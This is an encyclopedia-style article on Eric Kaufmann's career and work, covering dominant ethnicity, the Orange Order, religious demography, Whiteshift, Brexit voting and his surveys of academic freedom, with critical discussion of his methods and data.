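# Eric Kaufmann: career, main books and how he came to write about AI

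## Education and early research on ethnic majorities and religion, 1991 to 2017

Eric Kaufmann (born 1970) is a Canadian political scientist who studies ethnic majorities, nationalism and the political effects of population change. He is Professor of Politics at the University of Buckingham in England, where he directs the Centre for Heterodox Social Science. His best-known book is *Whiteshift* (2018), on immigration and the future of white majorities.

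Kaufmann, a specialist in ethnicity, has a place in debates about AI because of an argument over political bias in large language models. These models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. In *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) describe a consistent liberal orientation in the ethical and political answers of most commercial models, and treat its causes as unsettled. Kaufmann had no part in that study. He studies how progressive ideas about race and identity gain ground among educated people and in the institutions they run, and in his first book he asked a version of that question about American Protestants.

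Kaufmann earned a BA at the University of Western Ontario in 1991, then a master's degree (1994) and a doctorate (1998) at the London School of Economics. According to the University of Buckingham's staff page, he lectured at Southampton from 1999 to 2003 and moved to Birkbeck, University of London, in 2003. He spent 2008-09 as a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government and became a professor at Birkbeck in 2011. He resigned in 2023, citing political differences.

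### Dominant ethnicity

On his research site, *Eric Kaufmann's Dominant Ethnicity Page*, Kaufmann objects to the use of "ethnic" to mean "minority", which is common in everyday speech and in much scholarship, because nothing in the definition of ethnicity links the two. If an ethnic group is a community with a belief in shared ancestry, then the Japanese in Japan are as much an ethnic group as any immigrant community. Kaufmann uses the term "dominant ethnicity" for the ethnic group that has historically held the leading cultural and political position in a country. This group is usually the majority, but in *Majority Groups and Dominant Minorities* he also includes small ruling groups such as the Tutsis and the Alawis. The idea builds on the "dominant ethnie" of Anthony Smith, a theorist of nationalism. Kaufmann and Zimmer (2004) trace Smith's influence on the field in *'Dominant ethnicity'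 and the 'ethnic-civic' dichotomy*.

Kaufmann (2008), in *Themed section on dominant groups*, argues that the ethnic majority must be distinguished from the nation because the two no longer coincide. Canadians of British Protestant descent could once treat Canada's national story as their own. Since the 1960s, Western states have moved towards inclusive, "civic" definitions of membership, with colour-blind rules on immigration and citizenship, and Canada's national story is now multicultural rather than specific to that group. The old majority still exists and expresses its identity through other outlets, "some nasty, some benign". Kaufmann complains that officials still treat the majority as if it had no ethnicity, for instance by offering it only the label "white" on monitoring forms.

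Kaufmann and Oded Haklai argued that many countries move from a dominant minority to a dominant majority once the principle of majority rule takes hold, citing eighteenth-century France and post-Saddam Iraq as examples. They debated with the sociologist Andreas Wimmer whether the elites of early modern Europe had any ethnic consciousness. If those elites had none, the French example fails. In the same collection, David Brown used Thailand to argue that dominant majorities treat minorities generously when they feel confident and harshly when they feel threatened.

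### The Rise and Fall of Anglo-America

The United States was Kaufmann's main case. White Anglo-Saxon Protestants (WASPs) founded the country and set its culture, but by the 2000 census British Protestants made up less than a fifth of the population, as Kaufmann (2004) notes in *The rise and fall of Anglo-America*. Varzally (2005), in *The Rise and Fall of Anglo-America (Review)*, summarises his argument that the group caused its own decline, because two of its characteristic ideas, expressive individualism and egalitarianism, were incompatible with remaining dominant. Kaufmann rejects the explanations that other groups had more children, that they immigrated in much greater numbers, or that minorities forced their way in. He also rejects the view that the dominance never ended because Anglo-Protestants merged with other Europeans into a dominant white race.

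In Kaufmann's account, white Protestants adopted a myth of Anglo-Saxon descent after American independence, and intellectuals from Thomas Jefferson to Henry Adams embellished it. For most of the nineteenth century they saw no conflict between their rhetoric of equality and their own dominance, but some began to see one between the late 1890s and the 1930s. Reformers such as Jane Addams and John Dewey argued for a more inclusive nation, Protestant churches reached out to Jewish leaders, and bohemian artists in New York turned against the culture they had grown up in. Educated white Protestants gave up Anglo-Saxon identity, while the less educated kept it. Wartime propaganda against Hitler, and then the Cold War, gave the cosmopolitan view official backing, and the main institutions adopted it in the late 1960s. Nicholas Cull summarised the argument as "they did it to themselves" in his review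 of the book for Times Higher Education.

Cull preferred Kaufmann's detachment to the alarm of Samuel Huntington, the Harvard political scientist who had that year described Latino immigration as a threat to American identity. Cull also liked Kaufmann's proposed remedy, "liberal ethnicity", under which the state would be culturally neutral and WASP identity would be one option among many. Anyone could join any group, but the group would not have to change to suit them. Kaufmann drew on his own background as a Canadian of Jewish, Chinese and Hispanic ancestry whom most people take for an ordinary North American Anglo.

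Varzally was less sure about the history. She thought Kaufmann undervalued dissent among minorities and, by treating elite ideas as the main source of social power, largely overlooked everyone else. Her more serious criticism was that, although he conceded that racial minorities had done less well than white Americans, he gave too little attention to how lasting the gap was. If large racial inequalities outlasted the 1960s, then Anglo-Protestants lost their privilege over Catholics and Jews, but scholars who describe a white dominant group still have a case. The order of events does support Kaufmann on the narrower point about elite ideas, since the reformers were at work decades before minorities had much institutional power. But it doesn't show that the reformers would have acted without millions of new immigrants in the cities where they lived.

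### The Orange Order

Kaufmann next studied a dominant group that had resisted this kind of liberalism. His subject was the Orange Order, a Protestant fraternity dedicated to keeping Northern Ireland British. Protestants were for a long time the dominant ethnic group there, but Kaufmann told the economist Tyler Cowen on Conversations with Tyler that he does not regard the Order as white identity politics, since it has lodges in West Africa and among native Canadians.

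Kaufmann had unusually good data on the Orange Order. In *Orange Order Membership Data*, Kaufmann (2004) deposited figures from 1852 to 2002 for men's, women's and junior branches in Ireland, Canada and Scotland, including some for individual lodges. The Order also gave him access to its internal papers, and he published two books in 2007. *The Orange Order* (Kaufmann, 2007) follows the institution from the height of its influence in the early 1960s into crisis. The other book, written with Henry Patterson, covers the Order's ties to the Ulster Unionist Party.

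David Fitzpatrick, a historian at Trinity College Dublin who knew most of the same records, reviewed both volumes in "The Orange Order", published in *History Ireland*. He credited the project with the first reliable profile of the membership, drawn from lodge returns, officers' postcodes and a long run of Belfast nomination forms. Orangemen were most concentrated where there were many Catholics. Members had always been mostly working class, and the gentry and professionals who once led them had gradually left. Until 1972 the Order gave the governing Unionist party the local organisation it lacked, much as trade unions did for Labour. Direct rule from London then cut the Order off from policymaking.

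Fitzpatrick trusted Kaufmann's data more than his conclusions. Kaufmann cleared the Order of involvement in terrorism because its leaders had denounced it, although his own analysis showed that those leaders had little control over the rank and file. He inferred a shift towards a harder, "rebel" unionism from changing party loyalties, just before Ian Paisley's supposedly harder party went into government with Sinn Féin. In Fitzpatrick's view, he also wrote like an "investigator from outer space", with little grasp of what the lodge meant to its members. Kaufmann's next book drew a similar complaint, that its data were strong but it showed little sense of what people believe and why.

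### Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?

In 2004 Kaufmann ranked ideas above birth rates as a cause of change, but in *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* (2010) he nearly reversed that order. The book belongs to political demography, the study of how births, deaths, migration and age structure change politics. Kaufmann co-edited an Oxford volume on the field in 2012 with Jack Goldstone and Monica Duffy Toft. Sociologists of religion mostly study switching, in which people leave or join a faith. According to McClendon (2013), Kaufmann argues in the 2010 book that fertility and migration are now poised to matter more than switching in the West.

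In an interview MercatorNet published as *Shall the religious inherit the earth?*, he distinguishes two routes by which this happens. In the indirect route, people have large families because they are poor and rural. They also happen to be religious, and they bring their religion with them when they migrate. Their birth rates fall within a generation or two of arrival, but their faith often lasts longer, because for Muslims, Sikhs and Hindus in Europe it also marks them as ethnically different. In the direct route, people have large families because of their beliefs. Closed groups such as the Amish and the ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Jews have three to four times the birth rate of their co-religionists, and they retain most of their young people.

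Small gaps compound. Kaufmann reports that practising white Catholic women in France have about half a child more than secular white women, an advantage of 25 per cent. Take an imaginary country where 20 per cent of people are devout, every child keeps the parents' outlook, and the gap stays fixed. The ratio of devout to secular is then multiplied by 1.25 in each generation:

devout ÷ secular after *n* generations = (20 ÷ 80) × 1.25ⁿ

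The devout share rises from 20 per cent to about 24 after one generation and 33 after three, and passes half in the seventh, about two centuries from the start. A sect that starts at 5 per cent and has three times as many children as everyone else reaches 14 per cent after one generation, 32 after two and 59 after three. The Haredi share of first graders in the Jewish sector of Israel's schools grew at something like this faster rate, from several per cent in 1960 to a third by the time Kaufmann was writing.

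The argument depends on devout parents' children staying religious. In the French-style case, if 16 in every 100 devout children grow up secular and nobody converts the other way, the devout share does not rise. The sect with triple fertility could lose more than 60 in every 100 and still keep its 5 per cent share. The argument is therefore strong for the Amish and the Haredim but could easily fail for ordinary churchgoers, who are far more numerous. Kaufmann adds that falling birth rates can widen the relative gap, because five children against four is a 25 per cent advantage, while three against two is 50 per cent.

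Kaufmann's best-known projection was that Muslims would make up 5 to 15 per cent of the population in most West European countries by 2050 and 10 to 25 per cent by 2100, up from 2 to 6 per cent at the time. For Europe as a whole, that comes to about a fifth of the population in 2100, well short of "Eurabia", the Muslim-majority Europe that several writers were then predicting. He expected Muslim birth rates in Europe to fall to the level of the host population by 2030. He also forecast that secularisation would stop in north-western Europe by 2050 and then slowly reverse, and that Catholicism would be the largest religion in the United States by 2040. He expected conservative Christians, Muslims and Jews to ally against secular liberals.

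Malik (2015), in *From the Archives*, a reprint of his 2010 Observer review, accepted the numbers on Eurabia but disputed the framing. He argued that people absorb or reject secular and fundamentalist values rather than inheriting them. Muslim communities had strong secular movements a generation earlier, and politics, not birth rates, had weakened them. Malik also objected to grouping the Muslim Brotherhood with the Mormons. Kaufmann had a partial answer, telling MercatorNet that only "a creed that touches the emotional registers" could win over fundamentalists' children, and that socialism and relativism no longer could. He favoured secular nationalism, perhaps with moderate national religion, and "a repudiation of multiculturalism". But this concedes a good deal to Malik, because it makes retention, and therefore the whole projection, depend on which ideas are available.

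The Immanent Frame's *Demography and de-secularization* (2010) found Kaufmann's general argument familiar from the political scientists Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart. British Religion in Numbers' *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* judged his thesis least persuasive for Britain, where the most direct evidence concerned the Haredim and the facts were in dispute. The dispute is understandable, because Kaufmann said that the Haredim were 17 per cent of British Jews and had 75 per cent of the births. That implies a birth rate per head nearly fifteen times that of other British Jews. Families three or four times as large, in a younger community, would explain only part of the difference.

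### Affiliation and fertility since 2010

The fertility gap between religious and nonreligious people has lasted. Pew Research Center's *Religion, fertility and child-rearing* reports that American Christians aged 40 to 59 have had an average of 2.2 children, compared with 1.8 for people with no religion. The Survey Center on American Life (2025) thinks the gap is widening because births have fallen faster among the less religious.

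Religious switching has so far outweighed this birth-rate advantage. Pew Research Center's *Decline of Christianity in the U.S. Has Slowed, May Have Leveled Off* (2025) reports that 62 per cent of American adults are Christian and that 35 per cent have changed religion since childhood, with a net loss for Christianity. At that Christian share, a net loss of about 7 in every 100 children of Christians is enough to cancel a birth-rate advantage of 2.2 to 1.8. The Christian share has held roughly steady since 2019, which gives Kaufmann some support, but young adults remain far less religious than their elders, and no recent generation has become more religious with age. His forecast about American Catholics looks poor. Pew Research Center's *Religious affiliation*, based on a survey in the first half of 2026, puts Protestants at 40 per cent, the unaffiliated at 28 and Catholics at 21. The forecast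 relied on high Hispanic birth rates, which have since fallen below replacement level.

The pattern is similar worldwide. The share of people with no religion rose from 23.3 to 24.2 per cent between 2010 and 2020, according to a Pew Research Center report (2025) summarised in Religion Unplugged's *Why Islam Grew (And Christianity Didn't) Around The World*. The share rose even though people with no religion were older and had smaller families, partly because Christians left their churches. Ten years is a short time to test a theory about centuries, but the change went against Kaufmann's prediction. His figure for Muslims in Europe will take longer to judge, and it depends heavily on migration, which accounted for about 60 per cent of the growth in Europe's Muslim population between 2010 and 2016.

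By then Kaufmann had turned from studying the growth of minorities to studying how majorities react. The Centre for Science and Policy's *Professor Eric Kaufmann* lists a publicly funded research project on white working-class responses to diversity in Britain, which he finished with the think tank Demos in 2015. It also lists a Demos report, *Changing Places*, on how white British people respond to ethnic change. He was also editing the journal *Nations and Nationalism* and writing a book provisionally titled *Whiteshift: Immigration, Populism and the Myth of Majority Decline*.

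## Whiteshift and the argument over white identity, 2016 to 2019

Kaufmann was still writing *Whiteshift* when Britain voted to leave the European Union in June 2016 and Donald Trump won the US presidency that November. He published parts of the book's argument in a 2016 analysis of the Brexit vote and a 2017 paper on racism and immigration. The book came out in October 2018 and ran to more than 600 pages.

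### The argument of the book

Western countries with low birth rates have relied on immigration, and the white share of their populations has fallen. In the United States it fell from about 90 per cent in 1960 to 63 per cent in 2016, as Kaufmann noted in the Fabian Society's *Trump and Brexit*. He argues that this change unsettles voters who value order and continuity, even when they are comfortably off, but not voters who like novelty. In his view, the unsettled voters are attached to a real ethnic identity with its own myths and symbols, the kind of identity he had earlier called dominant ethnicity.

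Many people who oppose immigration on cultural grounds do not feel free to say so. Since the 1960s, educated people in the West have generally come to treat opposition to immigration as close to racism, and mainstream parties have avoided the cultural side of the subject. Kaufmann saw the effect in a focus group. A woman complained that she might have been the only English person on a Croydon tram. When another participant asked why that should affect her, she said that it didn't, and that she was worried about her grandchildren finding work. Kaufmann thinks that politicians also replaced cultural concerns with economic ones, and that populists won votes by raising the cultural concerns nobody else would voice.

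He blames this silence on "left-modernism", his name for an outlook that took root early in the twentieth century and came to treat race, gender and sexuality as sacred. The idea extends his account of American Protestant reformers in *The Rise and Fall of Anglo-America*. One result is what he calls "asymmetrical multiculturalism", which encourages minorities to keep their ethnic identity but discourages the majority from keeping its own.

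In *Whiteshift*, Kaufmann describes four ways white majorities respond to ethnic change: fight, repress, flee and join. Some people fight by voting for populists and for lower immigration. Others repress their unease, keeping quiet about it because they believe it is wrong. Some flee to whiter neighbourhoods, and others join by marrying across ethnic lines.

The book's title has two meanings. The first is the decline of white majorities. Birkbeck's *How should we talk about white majorities?* cites projections that minorities and people of mixed race will form the majority in most West European countries by the end of the century. The second is Kaufmann's forecast that white majorities will absorb other groups through intermarriage and become "mixed-race majorities that take on white myths and symbols", as quoted in the Claremont Review of Books. In Quillette's *How Can We Manage the Process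 of Western ‘Whiteshift’?* (2019), he compares these mixed-race majorities to modern Turks, most of whom trace their origins to Central Asia and overlook their Byzantine Christian ancestors.

These two meanings differ in how they count people of mixed ancestry. A child with one white and one Asian parent adds to the decline of whites in the projection and to the survival of the majority in the forecast. Population data can support the projection, but the forecast depends on how such people will think of themselves several generations from now and whether their neighbours will accept them as part of the majority.

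Kaufmann wants governments to make the transition easier for conservative whites to accept. He would slow immigration to a rate at which enough newcomers assimilate by choice, and give applicants "cultural points" based on how likely they are to assimilate. In *Why Evidence, not Narrative, must Guide Us* (2020), his reply to reviewers in the journal *Ethnicities*, he also opposes forcing everyone to adopt the same national symbols. He prefers "multivocalism", in which citizens connect to the nation through whichever symbols they like, including multicultural ones.

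### Predicting the Brexit vote

In *It's NOT the economy, stupid*, Kaufmann (2016) argued that most commentators had misread the referendum by treating a pattern among districts as if it held among individuals. They had explained the result by pointing to poor districts that globalisation had left behind. The average social class of white British residents explained 58 per cent of the variation in the Leave vote across the districts of England and Wales, but class explained only 1 to 2 per cent of the variation in voting intention among individuals. Districts differ far more in class than in personality, so district-level results exaggerate the importance of class.

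His data on individuals came from the 2015 British Election Study internet panel, which had more than 24,000 respondents. He asked how often one could correctly guess a person's intended Brexit vote from a single fact about them. A guess with no information would be right 50 per cent of the time. Knowing the person's region, income or social grade raised this to about 54 per cent, and knowing their age or education raised it to just over 60. Knowing their party support or attitudes to immigration raised it above 70. Knowing whether they thought European unification had gone too far raised it to close to 80, but Kaufmann conceded that this was nearly the same question as Brexit.

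Kaufmann was most struck by the link between voting Leave and support for the death penalty, which nobody had campaigned on. Of those most in favour of the death penalty, 71 per cent intended to vote Leave, compared with 20 per cent of those most opposed. Views on disciplining children followed a similar pattern. Psychologists call this cluster of attitudes "right-wing authoritarianism", but Kaufmann dislikes the term and calls it a preference for order over openness. He reports that class, income, education, age and gender together explain less than 10 per cent of the variation in support for the death penalty.

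The figures are good evidence that income was a poor guide to who leaned towards Leave, but weaker evidence about causes. The panel recorded intentions a year before the vote, and a correlation cannot show whether a taste for order produced the Leave vote or something else produced both. Richard Wilkinson, who wrote about the effects of inequality with Kate Pickett in *The Spirit Level*, made that objection in a comment under Kaufmann's article. He and Pickett argue that inequality makes a whole society more authoritarian, most strongly at the bottom. A survey inside one unequal country cannot test that, because all its respondents live with the same inequality.

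A person's level of income also doesn't show whether their finances are declining. Antonucci, Horvath and Krouwel found that an important part of the Leave vote came from people in an intermediate class whose finances were declining. In Kaufmann's comparison, someone whose middling income has been falling for years looks the same as someone whose middling income is secure.

Kaufmann attributed the voter revolts of 2016 to immigration and gave evidence for this in the Fabian Society article. An old preference for order does not explain why voters rebelled that year. After controls, the Leave vote among white British people was under 40 per cent in wards with no recent ethnic change and over 60 per cent in those where the East European population had grown fastest. In America, the share of whites giving Trump ten out of ten rose from just over 25 per cent to almost 70 per cent as the local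 Latino share increased by up to 30 points, though very few places had changed that much. This local evidence supports the book's thesis better than the death penalty figures, which concern a general wish for order rather than ethnicity.

### Racial self-interest and racism

Kaufmann (2017), in *‘Racial Self-Interest’ is not Racism*, a paper for the centre-right think tank Policy Exchange, argued that wanting to slow ethnic change is not necessarily racist. He took the term "racial self-interest" from Shadi Hamid of the Brookings Institution, who had written that he might have voted for Trump if he had been a working-class white American. Kaufmann reserves "racism" for irrational feelings about other races, such as fear, hatred, disgust or a belief that they are less intelligent, and for the wish to keep a race pure. He considers wanting one's own group to keep its share of the population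 partial, even clannish, but not racist. If it were racist, he argues, most people in Northern Ireland would be racists, since over 90 per cent vote for ethnic parties.

Kaufmann used YouGov surveys of 2,600 Americans and 1,600 Britons to test how the public distinguishes racism from racial self-interest. One question described a white American who identifies with her group and its history and supports reducing immigration to maintain its share of the population. Respondents could say that she was "just acting in her racial self-interest, which is not racist", that she was being racist, or that they didn't know. Excluding the don't-knows, 61 per cent of Americans chose self-interest. Other versions changed the woman's race, or had her support more immigration from her group's part of the world. The table gives the percentage of white voters who answered "racist".

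| The woman in the question | Clinton | Trump | Remain | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, wants less immigration | 73 | 11 | 47 | 5 |
| Minority, wants less immigration | 57 | 18 | 36 | 12 |
| White, wants more white immigration | 34 | 29 | 32 | 18 |
| Minority, wants more of her own group | 18 | 39 | 18 | 41 |

In Kaufmann's headline comparison, 73 per cent of white Clinton voters condemned a white woman who wanted less immigration, while 18 per cent condemned a Latina or Asian woman who wanted more. The two cases differ in both race and policy, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to asymmetrical multiculturalism. Whether both women want less immigration or both want more, the gap between white and minority is 16 points. Switching from less immigration to more makes a difference of 39 points. White Clinton voters did apply a double standard by race, but their dislike of immigration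 restriction was much stronger. Kaufmann notes that the direction of the policy matters most, though his headline comparison does not show this.

The wording probably helped his case too. In a pilot survey of about 200 Americans, recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, people could answer only "racist", "not racist" or "don't know". About two-thirds of both white and minority respondents said that cutting immigration to protect a group's share was racist. Kaufmann attributes the difference to the pilot's liberal lean, but 47 per cent of its Trump voters also said "racist", against 11 per cent of white Trump voters in the YouGov survey. The pilot included few Trump voters, so the comparison is rough, but the YouGov survey's option of "self-interest" may well have drawn people away from answering "racist". When the political scientist Robert Ford later questioned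 his use of unusual samples, Kaufmann replied that the two kinds of survey "broadly tell the same story". Clinton voters were more likely than Trump voters to call the restriction racist in both surveys, but the gap was 33 points in the pilot and 62 among whites in the YouGov survey.

Kaufmann also overstates the agreement between races. He writes that a majority of people of all racial backgrounds see self-interest rather than racism when a white person wants to restrict immigration, but 54 per cent of his British minority respondents said that such a person was being racist. For some questions he had as few as eight minority Leave voters, so the British survey cannot support a firm claim about minorities either way.

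Critics objected more to the idea than to the numbers. Saini (2017) accused the paper of presenting structural inequalities as "competing ethnic interests" and of using data irresponsibly. Discover Society's *The Legitimation of Racial Resentment* (2018) described it as an attempt by Kaufmann and the writer David Goodhart to narrow the taboo on racism so that it no longer covered white interests. The sociologist St Louis (2020), in *Post-millennial local whiteness*, treated the idea of a harmless preference for one's own group as part of a wider denial of racism.

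In *Separating ‘racial self-interest’ from racism doesn’t work*, Shaw (2019) accepted that a calculated attitude to race differs from outright hostility, but argued that both are forms of racism and that any account of Brexit has to begin with how campaigners weaponised immigration. His objection has force because motive cannot be the only test. An LSE article on a later survey in 18 countries, explaining Hamid's distinction, counts favouring white job applicants as racist, although this is also a form of racial self-interest. Defenders of the distinction therefore need to explain why it is racist to use race to decide who gets a job but not to decide how many people may enter a country. One possible reason is that a state owes equal treatment to its citizens but not to everyone who wants to come, though that argument is more about borders than about the meaning of racism.

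Kaufmann had a better answer to the columnist David Aaronovitch, who took "white" to mean a closed group defined by skin colour. In a letter to The Times, he wrote that he meant the white British, an ethnic community with a shared culture and a myth of common descent, into which Irish, Jewish and now African-Caribbean people were marrying. That definition fits the forecast in *Whiteshift*, but it fits less well with survey questions that asked about "a white American" and her group's share of the population.

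### Reception

Favorable reviewers admired the book's range and its willingness to take on the subject. Burleigh, in *Majority Report*, thought Kaufmann's command of opinion surveys and demography alone made it "a very substantial book". MacDougald, in New York magazine, admitted that the proposal to accept a moderate white identity politics could sound like "white nationalism-lite", but found the book honest and brave. In April 2019 Isaac Chotiner interviewed Kaufmann for the New Yorker under the headline "A Political Scientist Defends White Identity Politics". People on the far right also attacked Kaufmann, in videos accusing him of trying to persuade whites to accept "race suicide" through intermarriage.

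Kenan Malik, who had disputed the framing of Kaufmann's book on religion, made a similar complaint about this one. Malik (2018), in *White Identity and Demographic Change*, warned that concern with dignity was becoming dogma, and thought that a writer who saw the world mainly through demography could miss its social context. Malik (2019), in *White Identity and Working Class Politics*, observed that talk of white identity had been "Nazi-speak" a decade earlier and that mainstream commentators now defended it in Kaufmann's terms. Kaufmann generally answers fears of "mainstreaming" by saying that suppressing moderate majority identity also carries risks. He asks his critics how they know they are right, a question that applies equally to his own belief that discussing white interests openly would calm politics.

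Daniel Trilling's essay in the London Review of Books was the most detailed attack. Kaufmann had called white identity "an ethnic identity like any other", but Trilling doubted that it meant the same thing in a former settler colony such as the United States, in post-imperial Britain and in officially colour-blind France. He argued that these countries shared a history of power over people they classed as inferior. In his reply to reviewers in *Ethnicities*, Kaufmann doubts that power is a major source of identity, because attachments form early in childhood and survive a loss of status, as they did among Russians in the Baltic states after Soviet rule. This explains why people keep an identity, but the identity's content may still come partly from the period when the group was dominant.

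Trilling also asked why fear of white decline was so powerful in Hungary and Poland, which had very little immigration. Kaufmann had written in 2016 that news of ethnic change can shape opinion even in places that have not experienced it. That is plausible, but it implies that politicians and the media matter more than population figures alone would suggest, and Trilling thought the book neglected their role.

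Both Trilling and Ford found Whiteshift's treatment of the left unfair. Trilling noted that Kaufmann relied on anecdote, treated Marcel Duchamp, Herbert Marcuse and New Labour as a single trend, and passed over grassroots anti-racism, such as the strikes led by Asian women at the Grunwick works in the 1970s. Ford praised the book's variety of sources but called its picture of white politics rather Manichean. Kaufmann agreed with Ford that campus radicals do not represent the whole left and said that most academics are moderates. But he complained that the moderates could not say where the radicals should stop, because they had themselves made equity and diversity sacred.

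The sociologist John Holmwood thought the book was fatally flawed because it set out to rehabilitate white identity without discussing settler colonialism, slavery or Jim Crow segregation. Ford had also complained of omissions, and Kaufmann had replied that immigration was more relevant to present trends than slavery, and that he saw no need to repeat what everyone knew about the American South. He accepted that white identity may once have been anti-black, but took the 2016 American National Election Study to suggest that the two were no longer related, and put the burden of proof on those who said otherwise. He answered Holmwood more sharply, accusing him of arguing from "foundational narratives" without discussing data and of misreading the book, for instance by suggesting that it endorsed the theory of "white genocide", which the book rejects. Kaufmann is right to ask for current evidence,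 but a survey of how warmly white people feel towards black people would not measure the inherited differences in wealth and neighbourhood that concern critics like Holmwood.

By then the dispute had spread from the book to how people could debate its subject. Late in 2018 Kaufmann joined a London panel advertised as "Is rising ethnic diversity a threat to the West?" Scores of academics signed an open letter objecting to the framing, and the organisers changed the title but still held the event. Kaufmann and fellow panellist Matthew Goodwin, a political scientist, then wrote in Quillette that the signatories were using social pressure in place of argument. They ended by asking whether such people ought to be teaching impressionable young adults.

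## Academic freedom, think tanks and the move to Buckingham, 2020 to 2026

After the dispute over the London panel, Kaufmann began to measure how free people in universities felt to disagree with their colleagues. He started with students. In *Academic freedom in the UK* (2019), a report for Policy Exchange, he and Tom Simpson, a philosopher at Oxford, found that fewer than four in ten students who supported Leave felt able to share their views in class. In 2020 Kaufmann, Simpson and the political scientist Remi Adekoya published a second report under the same title, about academic staff.

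### The 2020 survey of British academics

*Academic freedom in the UK* (Adekoya, Kaufmann and Simpson, 2020) used a YouGov survey of 820 academics, 484 working and 336 retired. Earlier American researchers had emailed academics and heard back from a quarter of them at most, so people with strong feelings on the subject may have been more likely to reply. YouGov pays its panel members to answer surveys on many topics, and between 61 and 76 per cent of the academics on its panel took part. That makes the sample better than the earlier ones, although it had too few young and minority academics. Only 9 per cent of respondents placed themselves on the right, compared with 35 per cent in the centre and 53 per cent on the left.

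Among academics who called themselves "fairly right", 44 per cent said their department was hostile to people with their political beliefs, against 8 per cent of the "fairly left". About a third of those on the right had held back views in teaching or research for fear of harming their careers, compared with 10 to 15 per cent of everyone else. Academics on the left who held back usually did so about transgender rights. Of all respondents, 37 per cent would have been comfortable having lunch with someone who opposed admitting trans women to women's refuges, compared with 54 per cent with a Leave supporter and 86 per cent with a Remain supporter.

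Some of the starkest findings rest on very few people. One was that half of right-leaning academics working in the social sciences and humanities censored themselves. There were 16 such academics according to a footnote, but apparently 30 according to a note to the summary chart, so the finding describes eight people or perhaps fifteen. Another was that only 18 per cent of Leave voters working in those fields (four out of 22) thought a Leaver would feel comfortable saying so to colleagues. Adekoya and his co-authors admitted that this figure was uncertain, but still used it, "for the sake of argument", to estimate that only 3 per cent of academics in these fields would publicly declare support for Leave.

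The report's main evidence of discrimination came from a list experiment, a way of asking about things people don't like to admit. The researchers split the sample at random. One half saw three contentious statements and said only how many they agreed with. The other half saw the same three and a fourth, which was that they would try to avoid hiring a known Leave supporter. Nobody had to reveal which statements they accepted, but the averages give an estimate:

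share who would avoid hiring a Leaver = average number agreed with out of four − average number agreed with out of three

If the averages were 2.5 and 2, half the academics would be willing to discriminate. The survey's estimate was 32 per cent, although only 10 per cent agreed when asked directly. The margin of error on the 32 per cent estimate is probably more than ten points either way, with about 410 people in each half.

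If 32 per cent of academics would avoid hiring a Leaver, a panel of four has a 79 per cent chance (1 − 0.68⁴) of including at least one such academic. The report sets this against a 17 per cent chance for a left-wing candidate, but the two figures are not comparable. The first comes from a list experiment, which was run because people answer direct questions less honestly, and the second comes from a direct question, to which 6 per cent admitted bias. (Six per cent also gives 22 per cent for a panel of four, not 17.) With direct questions for both, a conservative candidate has a 34 per cent chance of meeting a biased panellist and a left-wing candidate 22 per cent, so the conservative is still at a disadvantage, but a much smaller one.

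The same problem affects the estimates for grants. When asked directly, 22 per cent of academics said they would mark down an application with a right-wing perspective, and 9 per cent said they would mark down a left-wing one. Adekoya and his co-authors thought such figures seemed, "if not low, nonetheless tolerable". But they reasoned that if people had admitted to only a third of their bias against Leavers, they were probably hiding other biases too. After adjusting for this, they estimated that 30 to 50 per cent of academics discriminated against the right, and 12 to 25 per cent against the left. The adjustment depends on a single question about Brexit, and the survey took place two months after Britain left the European Union.

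Few academics wanted to drive out colleagues. The survey described four researchers with unwelcome findings, such as that the British Empire had done more good than harm. Between 6 and 13 per cent of academics supported a campaign to oust any particular one of them, though a quarter of working academics in the social sciences and humanities supported at least one of the four campaigns.

### The 2021 report on Britain and North America

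Kaufmann extended the work to the United States and Canada in *Academic Freedom in Crisis*, a 195-page report for the Center for the Study of Partisanship and Ideology, an American think tank. He said in a Wall Street Journal article, *Academic Freedom Is Withering*, that he had drawn on eight surveys. His fullest summary is *The Threat to Academic Freedom*, published in Quillette in 2021. List experiments suggested that 40 per cent of American academics and 45 per cent of Canadian academics would not hire a known Trump supporter. In the social sciences and humanities, 70 per cent of American conservatives said they censored themselves. Academics under 35 were twice as likely as those over 50 to support at least one dismissal campaign, and Kaufmann expected intolerance to grow if the young did not change their minds with age.

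He also tested whether reading a statement in favour of diversity, modelled on one from the University of California, changed academics' opinions. In Britain, 39 per cent of those who read it said it was more important for reading lists to reflect students' race and gender than to consist of foundational texts, compared with 25 per cent of those who had not read it. The statement had no effect in the United States or Canada, and Kaufmann concluded that academics there had already made up their minds.

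In 2020 Kaufmann and his co-authors thought that academics leaned left largely because highly educated people do, and that discrimination was unlikely to be a significant cause. His 2021 explanation was bolder. He described universities as a "closed system", in which hostility drives conservatives out and their absence gives radicals more power. He had some evidence for this. Conservative graduate students worried more than others that their politics would make an academic career difficult, and right-leaning British academics were more likely to retire early. But he conceded that he could not tell how much of the imbalance came from discrimination rather than from stereotypes about academia or the interests of the people who go into it.

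The samples were also weaker than the British one. Kaufmann's North American surveys reached only 43 conservative academics and 40 conservative graduate students. He gives no response rates in Quillette, and at least one of his British surveys went out by email, the method the 2020 report had criticised. To reach more conservatives, he polled the National Association of Scholars, a group concerned with academic freedom, and 46 per cent of its members said they had been disciplined or threatened with discipline for their views. Wilson (2021), in *The Real Story of Discrimination in Academia*, called this a "horribly biased sample", because many scholars join the association after such an experience. Kaufmann acknowledged the self-selection but still used the figure to support the findings from his smaller samples.

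John K. Wilson also objected to the question about dismissal. For most of the hypothetical researchers, Kaufmann had asked whether people would support efforts by students or the administration to let a "staff member" know that they should find work elsewhere. Wilson thought this was rude but did not amount to firing someone. It would surely sound like a threat from an administrator, but students might only be expressing an opinion. Kaufmann and Goodwin had wondered whether the people who signed the 2018 open letter ought to be teaching young adults, presumably without meaning that anyone should sack them. In any case, Kaufmann (2021) said plainly in *Few Academics Support Cancel Culture* that support was low, at about one in ten.

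Wilson's main point was that leftists admitted to less discrimination in hiring than they faced. The table gives the percentage of academics in each political group who openly said they would discriminate against a conservative or left-wing job candidate. The British figures come from the 2020 report and the American ones from the 2021 report.

| Academic's own politics | Britain, against a conservative | Britain, against a leftist | US, against a conservative | US, against a leftist |
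|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 15 | 5 | 14 | 7 |
| Centre | 6 | 5 | 8 | 16 |
| Right | 3 | 20 | 2 | 17 |

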